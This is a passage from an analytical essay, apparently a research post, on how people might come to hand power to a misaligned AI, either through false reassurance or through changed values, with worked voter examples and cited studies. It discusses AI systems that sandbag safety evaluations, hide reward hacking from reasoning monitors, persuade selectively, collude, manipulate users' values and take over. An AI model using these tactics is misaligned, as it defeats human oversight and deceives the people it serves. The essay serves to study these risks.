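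Awareness can't be the whole answer because, as Colburn (2011) observes in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, people rarely cultivate their desire for food or sleep consciously, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous. He objects instead to covert influence, where a person is "necessarily unaware" of what explains her preference. This separates the fox from someone who knows the grapes are out of reach and deliberately learns to enjoy what she has. If an argument about the failings of human governments changed Ruth's mind, she can know that and still be convinced. If her assistant praised her whenever she spoke well of AI rule, the praise might influence her only if she didn't see what the assistant was doing.

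Colburn's standard still permits some troubling cases. An AI could choose only those that favour AI rule from thousands of sound arguments, and tell Ruth that it was doing so. She would hear only one side, even though nothing was covert.

Another standard is whether the earlier self would have endorsed the change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) discusses people's preferences about how their own preferences should change, and most people would presumably prefer not to be manipulated. The paper adds that a weak preference of this kind shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. A larger problem is that the standard would reject some good changes, since bigots seldom approve in advance of losing their bigotry. Advance approval also isn't enough to make a change acceptable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a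 man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could help him become one, but living as a poet would make him hate being one.

A person's higher-order wishes, meaning wishes about what to want, can also be part of the problem. Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but was raised to want to be a woman without such disobedient wishes. If autonomy meant obeying her higher-order wish, she could be autonomous only by suppressing the desire that seems most her own. Someone who has learned to be ashamed of wanting a say in government would be in a similar position.

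The last standard is whether the new values survive informed reflection. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages an AI had drafted for them, including one who said "it wasn't me". Such regret is good evidence that something went wrong. But Ruth may feel none, since she would be reflecting with the values whose origin is in doubt. Lukes suggested looking at what people choose when they are relatively free of the power in question, and cited women's groups in Andhra Pradesh whose members soon stopped seeing traditions of deference as good. His critic Ted Benton asked how much of that power must be withdrawn, how anyone would know that a third party hadn't taken over, and why an outside observer should choose the conditions. Even if Ruth spent a year away from the AI, it could still influence her through friends who kept using it.

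Kanwal and Tran combine several of these standards. They want people's values to develop in ways that stay coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and that leave people better able to handle uncertainty. When these standards conflict, how the change came about deserves the most weight. The earlier self is biased towards the old values and the reflecting self towards the new ones, but we can describe what happened to Ruth without first taking either side.

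### How each route can lead to the other

False reassurance can change people's values because people let an adviser they trust influence what they value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds this assumption into a mathematical model. Each user has a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of the user's values. At every step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values, while the user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the estimate. If the model's other influences are ignored, each step multiplies the gap between the two by 1 − α − λ.

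If α and λ are both 0.1, the gap shrinks by 20% per step and the two meet halfway. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0, the gap shrinks just as fast, but only the user moves. Measuring alignment by the size of the gap would show the same improvement in both cases.

In the model, people's use of the assistant also depends only on that gap. This can produce what Tomašev and colleagues call a "trust trap", in which user and assistant agree with each other while both lose touch with the world. They worry mainly about an assistant that holds people to their old values. The model would work the same way for a misaligned assistant that pulled people towards new values, though it assumes rather than tests that trust brings influence.

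There is some small-scale experimental evidence for this influence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations with a chatbot moved people's moral judgments in a chosen direction, and that the shift was still present 14 days later. That is a long time for one conversation to have an effect, but it is little evidence about whether ten years of conversations could produce someone like Ruth.

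Voting for the AI could itself change what people value. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people tend to like an option more after choosing it and like the options they rejected less, especially if their preferences were initially weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with failing projects they have already invested in. Martin might vote yes because he thinks the AI is safe, then spend several years defending his vote. By the time he learned the truth, he might value human rule at less than the 60 that would once have changed his mind. Sharma and colleagues expect such effects to compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs instead of what they care about.

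Changed values can lead to false reassurance by making it seem less important to check whether the AI is safe. Before either voter changed, a perfect inspection of the AI would have been worth 12 points to each of them. With probability 0.3, it would have shown the AI to be aligned, and they would have gotten AI rule, worth 100. Otherwise they would have kept human rule, worth 60. That averages 72, compared with 60 without the inspection. The inspection is now worth nothing to Ruth, because she would vote yes whatever it found. If enough voters are like her, a government has little reason to pay for inspections, and Martin loses the evidence that could have corrected him.

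The two changes can also combine in one person. Suppose a voter's p rises from 0.3 to 0.55, while the value of human rule falls from 60 to 50. AI rule is now worth 55, so this voter accepts it. Both changes were needed, since the voter would have compared 55 with 60 if only the belief had changed, and 30 with 50 if only the values had.

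## How people could come to believe a misaligned AI is safe

Martin's estimate of the probability that the AI is aligned rose from 0.3 to 0.79 because it had given ten years of good advice. He might also have relied on official safety tests, on engineers who read the system's reasoning, or on what the system told him about AI. Any of these can make a misaligned system look safe, sometimes without anyone intending it to.

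### Safety tests that a misaligned system can pass

A safety test is only useful before people hand over control, but at that stage a patient misaligned system has good reason to behave as well as an aligned one. A commenter on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicted that such a system would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the deployment of robots able to run civilisation, and then take over. The commenter added that, apart from the takeover, much the same would probably happen if alignment really were solved.

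An AI system could behave well all the time, or only when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The company saw such reasoning increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself, but a model would need it to evade monitoring. A model might also stop writing this reasoning down where researchers can read it.

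A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring, but a model could get one by doing badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

People may miss a dangerous ability because nobody has built a test for it yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide things from anyone reading that reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist.

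An imperfect test can still be informative, and voters who know its weaknesses can allow for them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how far a test's designer can sway a rational audience that knows exactly how the test works. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses what investigation to run and must report the result truthfully to a judge. In the referendum, the designer could be a developer who wants the country to accept its AI.

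The voters start at p = 0.3 and need 0.6 to accept. If the developer publishes nothing, they refuse. A perfect test would win them over 30% of the time. The developer can do better with a test that passes every aligned system and 2/7 of the misaligned ones. Out of 100 systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Misaligned | 20 | 50 | 70 |
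| All systems | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 50 systems that pass, 30 are aligned, so after a pass voters put the probability p that the system is aligned at exactly 0.6. AI rule and human rule are then worth the same to them, and the example assumes that they accept AI rule in a tie. The developer therefore wins half the time, and 40% of the systems that pass are misaligned. If a laxer test passed 3/7 of misaligned systems, only 30 of the 60 that passed would be aligned, and voters would refuse AI rule because p would be only 0.5.

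These voters have made no mistake. If the system fails the test, they keep human rule, worth 60. If it passes, they get AI rule, worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. Their overall average is therefore 60, the same as without the test, although a perfect test would have raised it to 72. The guarantee for rational listeners holds because they could always ignore the result. But in 20 cases out of 100, an electorate that understood everything would still hand power to a misaligned AI.

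Reassurance harms voters on average only if they are wrong about the test or about whoever designed it. Suppose they accept any system that passes, and the test passes every aligned system and a fraction f of misaligned ones. Their average outcome is 72 − 42f, which is below 60 whenever f is above 2/7. Martin treats the AI's ten-year record as a test that one misaligned system in nine would pass. If he were right, the average outcome would be about 67. It would be 51 if half of misaligned systems would pass, and 30 if all of them would.

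Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the designer settles on a test in advance and can't hide the result. A real developer might run five independent versions of the 2/7 test and publish only a pass. About 81% of misaligned systems would pass at least one version, so the announcement should move voters from 0.3 to only 0.34. Voters who believed there had been only one test would move to 0.6 and accept, and the average outcome would be 38. Participants in the coin-jar experiment made this kind of mistake.

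### Training that hides warning signs

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of cheating. But if training penalises a model for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training. Anyone who tracked only those words would have thought the model was becoming more honest. But signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the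 share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

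Unlike most of the evidence on false reassurance, this result is about AI safety itself, because developers use models' written reasoning to judge whether they are trustworthy. However, it did not measure what anyone believed, and Google noticed the problem, which it cites as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The same thing can happen without anyone penalising mentions of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models that learned to cheat during training. Some training runs included a "KL penalty", which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Models trained with it still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may also have limited misalignment, since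 models trained without it showed more misalignment in other tests.

Martin will never read an AI system's reasoning himself. If honest engineers told him that mentions of cheating in that reasoning had fallen by 61%, the figure would be true, but he would be wrong to feel reassured by it.

### Selective and false advice

An AI that people consult every day can influence what they believe about AI, and it may not have to lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests, as a hunch, that persuasion will often consist of highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. In its example, an AI tries to make a politician distrust a longtime adviser. A colleague remarks on the adviser's absences, a think tank publishes unflattering graphs, and constituents send angry emails. The AI is behind much of this. When the politician asks it for the opposing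 case, it gives the weakest arguments available.

Evidence like this misleads people who count it several times. Suppose Martin starts with a 0.3 probability that the AI is aligned. He then reads five reports that it is safe, and thinks each is twice as likely to appear if the AI is aligned as if it is misaligned. If the reports were independent, his odds would double five times and his probability would rise to 0.93. If all five repeat one source, his odds should double only once, raising his probability to 0.46, and he should still vote no.

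There is good experimental evidence that selected information persuades people, although it comes from politics. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared a control group with the participants whom a model had tried to persuade.

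Models were most persuasive when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two campaigning techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and for one model, part of the effect remained a month later.

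The models made 466,769 checkable claims. Automated checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they had initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

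The false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to fabricate information, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. They also found no sign that conversations with more false claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of producing so many claims. A misaligned AI might therefore be able to persuade people that it is safe by making many claims, most of them true, which would also be harder for fact-checkers to object to.

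These results are only an analogy for beliefs about AI safety. Agreement with a political statement can depend on beliefs or values, and the 0–100 scale doesn't show which. Still, if facts persuade people more than moral appeals do, a short conversation with a current model may be more likely to produce a voter like Martin than one like Ruth.

An AI could also give people too favourable a picture of AI without trying to. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations on investments, subjects to study, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This may have been good advice, so the researchers also compared the models' estimates with official US records. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11%, and for closely matched other jobs by 3.5%. Changing only the job title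 to its AI counterpart raised the estimates by about 10%, while the AI jobs in the matched pairs paid 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI courses award, by about 28% more than for similar computing courses.

A model that overestimates salaries in machine learning does not necessarily overestimate the safety of AI government. Trabelsi and colleagues do cite a more relevant survey-based study, in which language models gave more positive responses than people did about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). If that attitude influenced the models' advice about the referendum, millions of voters would receive advice that leaned the same way, whereas ordinary mistakes by human advisers would at least partly cancel out.

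### Trust earned on other matters

Martin can learn from a decade of accurate budget forecasts that the AI is competent, but he learns much less from them about what it would do with a police force. People may still carry trust over from one matter to another, particularly when they can check the first but not the second.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied trust through conversations about science and logic. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their own answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants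 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question participants were unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended with one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the model always argued for a wrong answer. Some of the 420 saw only a one-line hint from the AI. The table shows how many of those who had a conversation with the AI adopted its answer to the final question.

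| Participant's own answer | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, and the 10-point gap in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, people learned to discount a bad adviser, though 61% of those who were unsure still followed one that had been wrong four times in a row.

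The 67% is the most worrying figure for someone in Martin's position. After being right four times, a model persuaded two-thirds of participants to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Participants were easier to mislead because they had received feedback on every earlier question, much as Martin can check the AI's forecasts against what happened.

An AI may not need a long record to persuade people. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any record, GPT-5 persuaded participants who disagreed with it 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 50% of the time. In a comparison that adjusted for how often each side argued for the truth, a good record raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90%, while the humans' rate hardly changed. The researchers had not planned that comparison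 in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

People also had trouble explaining why an adviser was wrong. Students who had received feedback on an adviser that was wrong four times rated the likelihood of two explanations on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave 5.7 to the adviser having made errors and 5.9 to it having been instructed to mislead. If Martin caught the AI saying something false, he might well think it was an honest mistake.

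Unlike the referendum, the experiments involved low-stakes puzzles and conversations lasting minutes, and nobody had to judge whether an AI was safe. The adviser also made all its arguments because it was instructed to, so the results show how people respond to a misleading AI, not how often an AI would mislead them without such instructions.

A system can also earn trust by agreeing with people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. They gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum had judged that a poster behaved badly, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

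Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, who either read a model's response to an imaginary quarrel or talked to a model about a real quarrel of their own. Those who got a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A sycophantic model might similarly encourage a voter who hopes that AI rule will be safe, but the experiments tested personal conflicts, not opinions about AI.

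Greater trust doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance of winning £97 and asked how they would split it with a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest got no advice. Participants found the AI considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant.

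The AI in this experiment was not trying to persuade anyone. When it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, compared with about £36 for the human advisers, so following either would have led to much the same donation. The AI also seems to have adjusted its advice to the person it was talking to, because when Maier and colleagues asked it directly how to split the money, it gave everything to the charity in all 20 trials. The study is a good reason not to treat ratings of trust as if they were votes, but it doesn't show that people would resist an AI they trusted if it had something to gain from their decision. Participants also rated the more sycophantic advisers, human or AI, as less manipulative, which is a problem if flattery is one way advisers manipulate people.

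### Whether anyone would expose the lie

A lie from a capable adviser is hard to catch because trusting the adviser usually gives good results. Suppose an AI gives a minister a thousand pieces of advice a year and one of them is a deliberate lie. If the minister follows all of it, they will be deceived once. Checking all of it would make them slower than rivals who don't, and they may still miss the lie because it looks no different from the other 999 pieces of advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that the minister's colleagues will probably be relying on the AI as well, so they may just repeat its advice when asked for a second opinion.

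This is a better reason to trust the AI's forecasts than to trust what it says about itself. The minister could follow its advice on the budget and still insist on an outside inspection before the handover, where a mistake would do far more harm than the delay. But the minister would need to see that whether the AI is safe is a different question from whether its advice is good, and ten years of being right to trust it would not prepare the minister well to see that.

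One objection is that opposition politicians, journalists and rival AI companies would all have strong reasons to expose a false claim that the AI is safe. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports the more general objection that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be hacked suddenly.

The essay's counterexamples are Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, who overcame that kind of resistance. An AI could support many ambitious people, drop those who fail and wait for a crisis. The historical cases show that resistance can fail, but they're weak precedents for false reassurance. As the essay mentions, Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. They succeeded even though people could have read about their aims, while a misaligned AI in Martin's country would have to hide its own.

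*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* replies more specifically that a correction has to reach people and then change their minds. An AI that summarises the news for a politician can leave out the correction or describe it unfairly. Even if the correction reaches the politician, it may look like one argument against many. The post gives the historical example of tobacco executives who kept maintaining that smoking was safe, despite attempts to correct them.

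Rival AIs would help only if they wanted to expose the lie and had access to the evidence. They might collude instead, even if their goals differ. They may also be biased. Trabelsi and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to favour AI-generated content. If two trusted systems openly contradicted each other, people might side with the one they prefer, dismiss the dispute as an error or stop trusting both. According to the post, people who stop trusting AI will probably lose out to competitors who still trust it.

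That last claim may be too strong for a single decision about safety, since a country can use AI everywhere and still refuse to give it control of the police. But accusations do have a credibility problem. Suppose Martin is at 0.79 when a rival company's AI announces that the system is misaligned. He thinks the rival would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because it wants the contract. The accusation should lower his p only to 0.72, and he still votes yes. If the same accusation came from someone who would make it only 10% of the time about a safe system, such as a reputable independent evaluator, his p would fall back to 0.3.

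Critics who warn about every system will therefore have little effect on Martin, even when they are right. A misaligned AI only has to keep credible critics from reaching him, and enough voters like him, until the handover is complete.

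## How people could come to want AI rule

Ruth's valuation of misaligned AI rule rose from 0 to 70. An AI trained to win her approval might have made her easier to please, or she might have grown attached to it. Campaigners might have persuaded her that machines deserve to rule. Or she might have found the prospect of losing power so painful that she was glad of a reason to welcome it. A safety report could not have caused the rise by itself, because it changes only what people believe about the system.

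### What people want now

Few people are in Ruth's position today. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. A smaller majority, 59%, rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

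These were hopeful scenarios, in which AI does not kill anyone. Ruth and Martin both started out valuing rule by an aligned AI at 100 and human rule at 60, but many of the respondents evidently don't prefer AI rule. Someone who values it at 40 would vote no even if they were certain the AI was aligned, so reassurance about safety can't win them over. Either their values would have to change, or they would have to come to believe that life under AI would be better than they had pictured.

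*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five other national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and someone who wants slower progress could still accept AI rule eventually.

The answer also depends on what people think they would be replacing. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Madrid, 51% of Europeans favoured giving an algorithm some of the seats in their national parliament. That is far short of AI rule, and some respondents, like Frank, may have been thinking mostly of the politicians it would replace.

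### Training an AI to win approval

An AI could change what people want without anyone intending it to. Wei Dai worried in 2018 that well-meaning AI might corrupt human values by accident, and Carroll and colleagues show how an incentive to corrupt them could arise.

In their conspiracy example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores each showing at −100, but once the AI has influenced him he scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0, and that developers train the AI to collect the highest total, with Bob judging each step by the values he has at the time. The first showing costs the AI 100 points and every later one earns 100, so over H steps it gets:

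−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

The AI breaks even after two steps and is 800 points ahead after ten. If its horizon (the number of steps it takes into account) is longer than two, its best policy is to influence Bob every time. Those ten steps are worth −1,000 by Bob's original values.

Influence that loses the AI more points at first can still be worthwhile over a longer horizon. If the first showing lost it 1,000 points instead of 100, the AI would be ahead from the twelfth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the average score after the change is higher than the best the AI could get without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

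Shortening a system's planning horizon would rule out slow forms of influence, but it encourages others, such as clickbait. Clickbait raises a user's interest now and erodes their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Some real systems work roughly like the one in the example. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error from clicks optimise for people's reactions at each moment. Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, so an answer can flatter or mislead people before they judge it. But the examples prove only that the incentive exists. A real AI would also have to discover the higher-scoring strategy in training and be able to carry it out.

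They also don't show which route the AI would take. A conspiracy theorist has acquired false beliefs, and Bob might lose interest in the theories if someone corrected those beliefs. Because Bob's "cognitive state" covers both beliefs and values, the AI earns the same 100 points whichever it changes. An AI trained on approval would therefore have no reason to prefer producing voters like Ruth to voters like Martin, and would produce whichever kind was easier.

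Asking Bob what he wants doesn't solve the problem, because his answer depends on when someone asks. He starts out wanting the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, but once influenced, he wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing. This makes the example normatively ambiguous.

Letting the earliest answer decide can cause "reward lock-in". If developers first ask Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one and win him back if he loses interest. Asking again later may not help, since he may give the same answer. A government that polled Ruth's country every year to check that people still wanted AI rule would have the same problem.

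The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare go wrong in different ways.

| What the AI maximises | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's values at that moment | Influencing Bob pays off over any horizon longer than two steps |
| Satisfaction with everything, by the person's final values | Influencing Bob pays off even over one step |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial values | The AI may lock those values in, or push the would-be poet into a life he hates |
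| Satisfaction by the values the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those values, and may still have reason to influence them |
| Satisfaction at each moment, as long as values change just as they would have without the AI | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Immediate satisfaction | The AI chooses clickbait and is less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of values that the developers consider correct | The developers have to choose the set, and serving it may still change the person |
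| The best outcome among policies that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction | If the selves disagree sharply, the AI can only do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change. This is some comfort about an AI tutor. But people can usually avoid a friend whose help becomes unwelcome, and it is harder to avoid an AI that runs the budget and the police.

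### Attachment to AI

People sometimes become attached to particular AI models. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

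Strong attachment to ChatGPT seems to be uncommon, but even a small share of its users is a lot of people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be about 1.2 million people. The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimates that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps. It describes the evidence on psychological effects as mixed, with a small share of users showing signs of greater loneliness and less contact with other people.

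People may grow more attached to AI because the personas that encourage attachment are the ones that spread. Kulveit (2025), an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that where nobody moderates AI personas, selection favours those that get resources from people, for example by claiming to be conscious or by arousing a wish to protect them. Kulveit says that some GPT-4o personas have already persuaded people to give them resources and to advocate AI rights. Developers have a commercial reason to discourage such behaviour, since they want their assistants to appear harmless, and they often instruct them to deny being conscious.

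Wanting to keep an AI companion is very different from wanting it to govern. The GPT-4o protesters asked a company to keep a product available, and some mainly liked the way it wrote. A person could love one AI and distrust every other, including one running for office.

But attachment could affect a vote without making anyone want a misaligned ruler. Suppose it adds b points to the value of AI rule, whether or not the AI is aligned. For a voter who puts the probability of alignment at 0.3, AI rule is then worth 30 + b, and they vote yes if b is above 30. If they learned that the AI was misaligned, AI rule would be worth only b, and they would vote yes only if b were above 60. A voter with a b of 40 would therefore vote yes out of affection, but would change their mind on learning that the AI was misaligned.

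### The case for an AI successor

Some people openly argue that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity or take over its leading role. This view is called *successionism*. Its supporters have several arguments, not all of which depend on a low opinion of people.

One argument treats AIs as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec saw future machines as "mind children", built in our likeness, so he was not very alarmed that they might take over. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, also compares AIs to children. In an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

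Sutton also argues that what is valuable about humanity need not depend on human biology. He told Jacobin that our understanding, intelligence and consciousness could continue without "meat humans" (*Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that people with such aims are playing dice with humanity's future, and that he thought this should be a crime.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the journalist Sigal Samuel, describes a symposium on creating a "worthy successor" that Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thought that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience and moral value that people can't imagine, perhaps we should let it.

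These arguments have a serious point, because if an AI could suffer or enjoy its life, it is hard to see why its experiences would count for nothing just because it is made of silicon. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former successionist who now disagrees with that view, still finds the arguments compelling and sees no scientific reason why people must always be superior to machines.

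But that doesn't establish that AI should replace us. The AIs that companies build might not be conscious, or might have miserable lives. Even if their lives were good, they could live alongside people, as children usually do with their parents for decades. Few parents who hope their children will outlive them would agree to let the children kill them. Vox's main objection is that value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. A successionist could answer that the AIs would be valuable to themselves too. That seems right, but it is a reason to treat the AIs well, not an obvious reason for people to disappear.

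Kulveit adds that successionists can shift between two claims. One is that some form of succession might eventually be desirable, perhaps after people have become much wiser. The other is that the forms we are likely to get if nobody prevents them would be good. The first claim is fairly easy to defend, but a country deciding whether to hand over power now would need the second to be true.

Like Hannah, someone who accepted Faggella's argument might vote yes even after learning that the AI was misaligned. But a false belief about the AI's consciousness could still lead them to vote against their own values, because if the AI felt nothing, then by their standards the flame would have gone out. A misaligned AI that wanted their vote could hide that it felt nothing, even though it had no need to deceive them about its goals.

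It is hard to tell how many people hold such views. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US AI policy attended the symposium. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans didn't survive, because AIs trained on human writing would preserve something of the human spirit. But attendees didn't necessarily share these views. One, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* describes a smaller group within the industry as "successionist-lite", meaning they are indifferent to AIs running things or even prefer it.

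Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label obscures a larger group of people who reject AI successionism but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species. They hope to become posthumans themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. If the AI in the referendum offered them no such future, they might oppose it as firmly as anyone.

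A more common position in the industry is "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had determined that it was fully aligned. His position is closer to Martin's than to Ruth's, because he would presumably withdraw his support if the AI turned out to be misaligned. Teslo also describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't prefer handover but saw no other option. This employee sounds more like Victor.

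Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites one writer, Teslo, who estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have all spoken against it. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies and their leaders know people don't want handover, but have no better plan for superintelligent AI. If so, they could end up overseeing a handover that few of them wanted.

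AI systems could also argue for AI rule themselves. According to Kulveit, they already spread successionist ideas, usually in softer forms such as talk of "partnership" between humans and AI. Ordinary assistants may say that succession is possible in theory while stressing that people should be protected. Kulveit thinks the overall effect is unclear.

### Relief from distress

Some people may accept the arguments for succession because they make a frightening future easier to bear, whether or not the arguments are good. Kulveit's account of why successionism might spread starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. People repeat and combine ideas, and those that relieve a widespread dissonance tend to catch on even if they are false.

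AI creates several such conflicts. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to think of themselves as good. Others value their skill and independence, and expect machines to make both obsolete. People who have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually improves life must face the possibility that AI won't. Thinking about extinction is also dreadful in itself, and people dislike being on the losing side of history.

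Successionism can ease all of these by presenting the builder as a hero and the loss of human power as progress. Kulveit thinks it will draw on existing ideas, such as guilt about what people have done to animals and the environment, or the belief that history has a fixed direction. The successful campaigns against racism are another source, since people who admire them may hesitate to defend a preference for humans if someone calls it a prejudice.

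A developer can also relieve this distress by deciding that good people should build AI before bad people do, or that the risk isn't very high. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than these responses. Deciding that the risk is low is a change of belief, so the same distress could lead many more people to Martin's position than to Ruth's.

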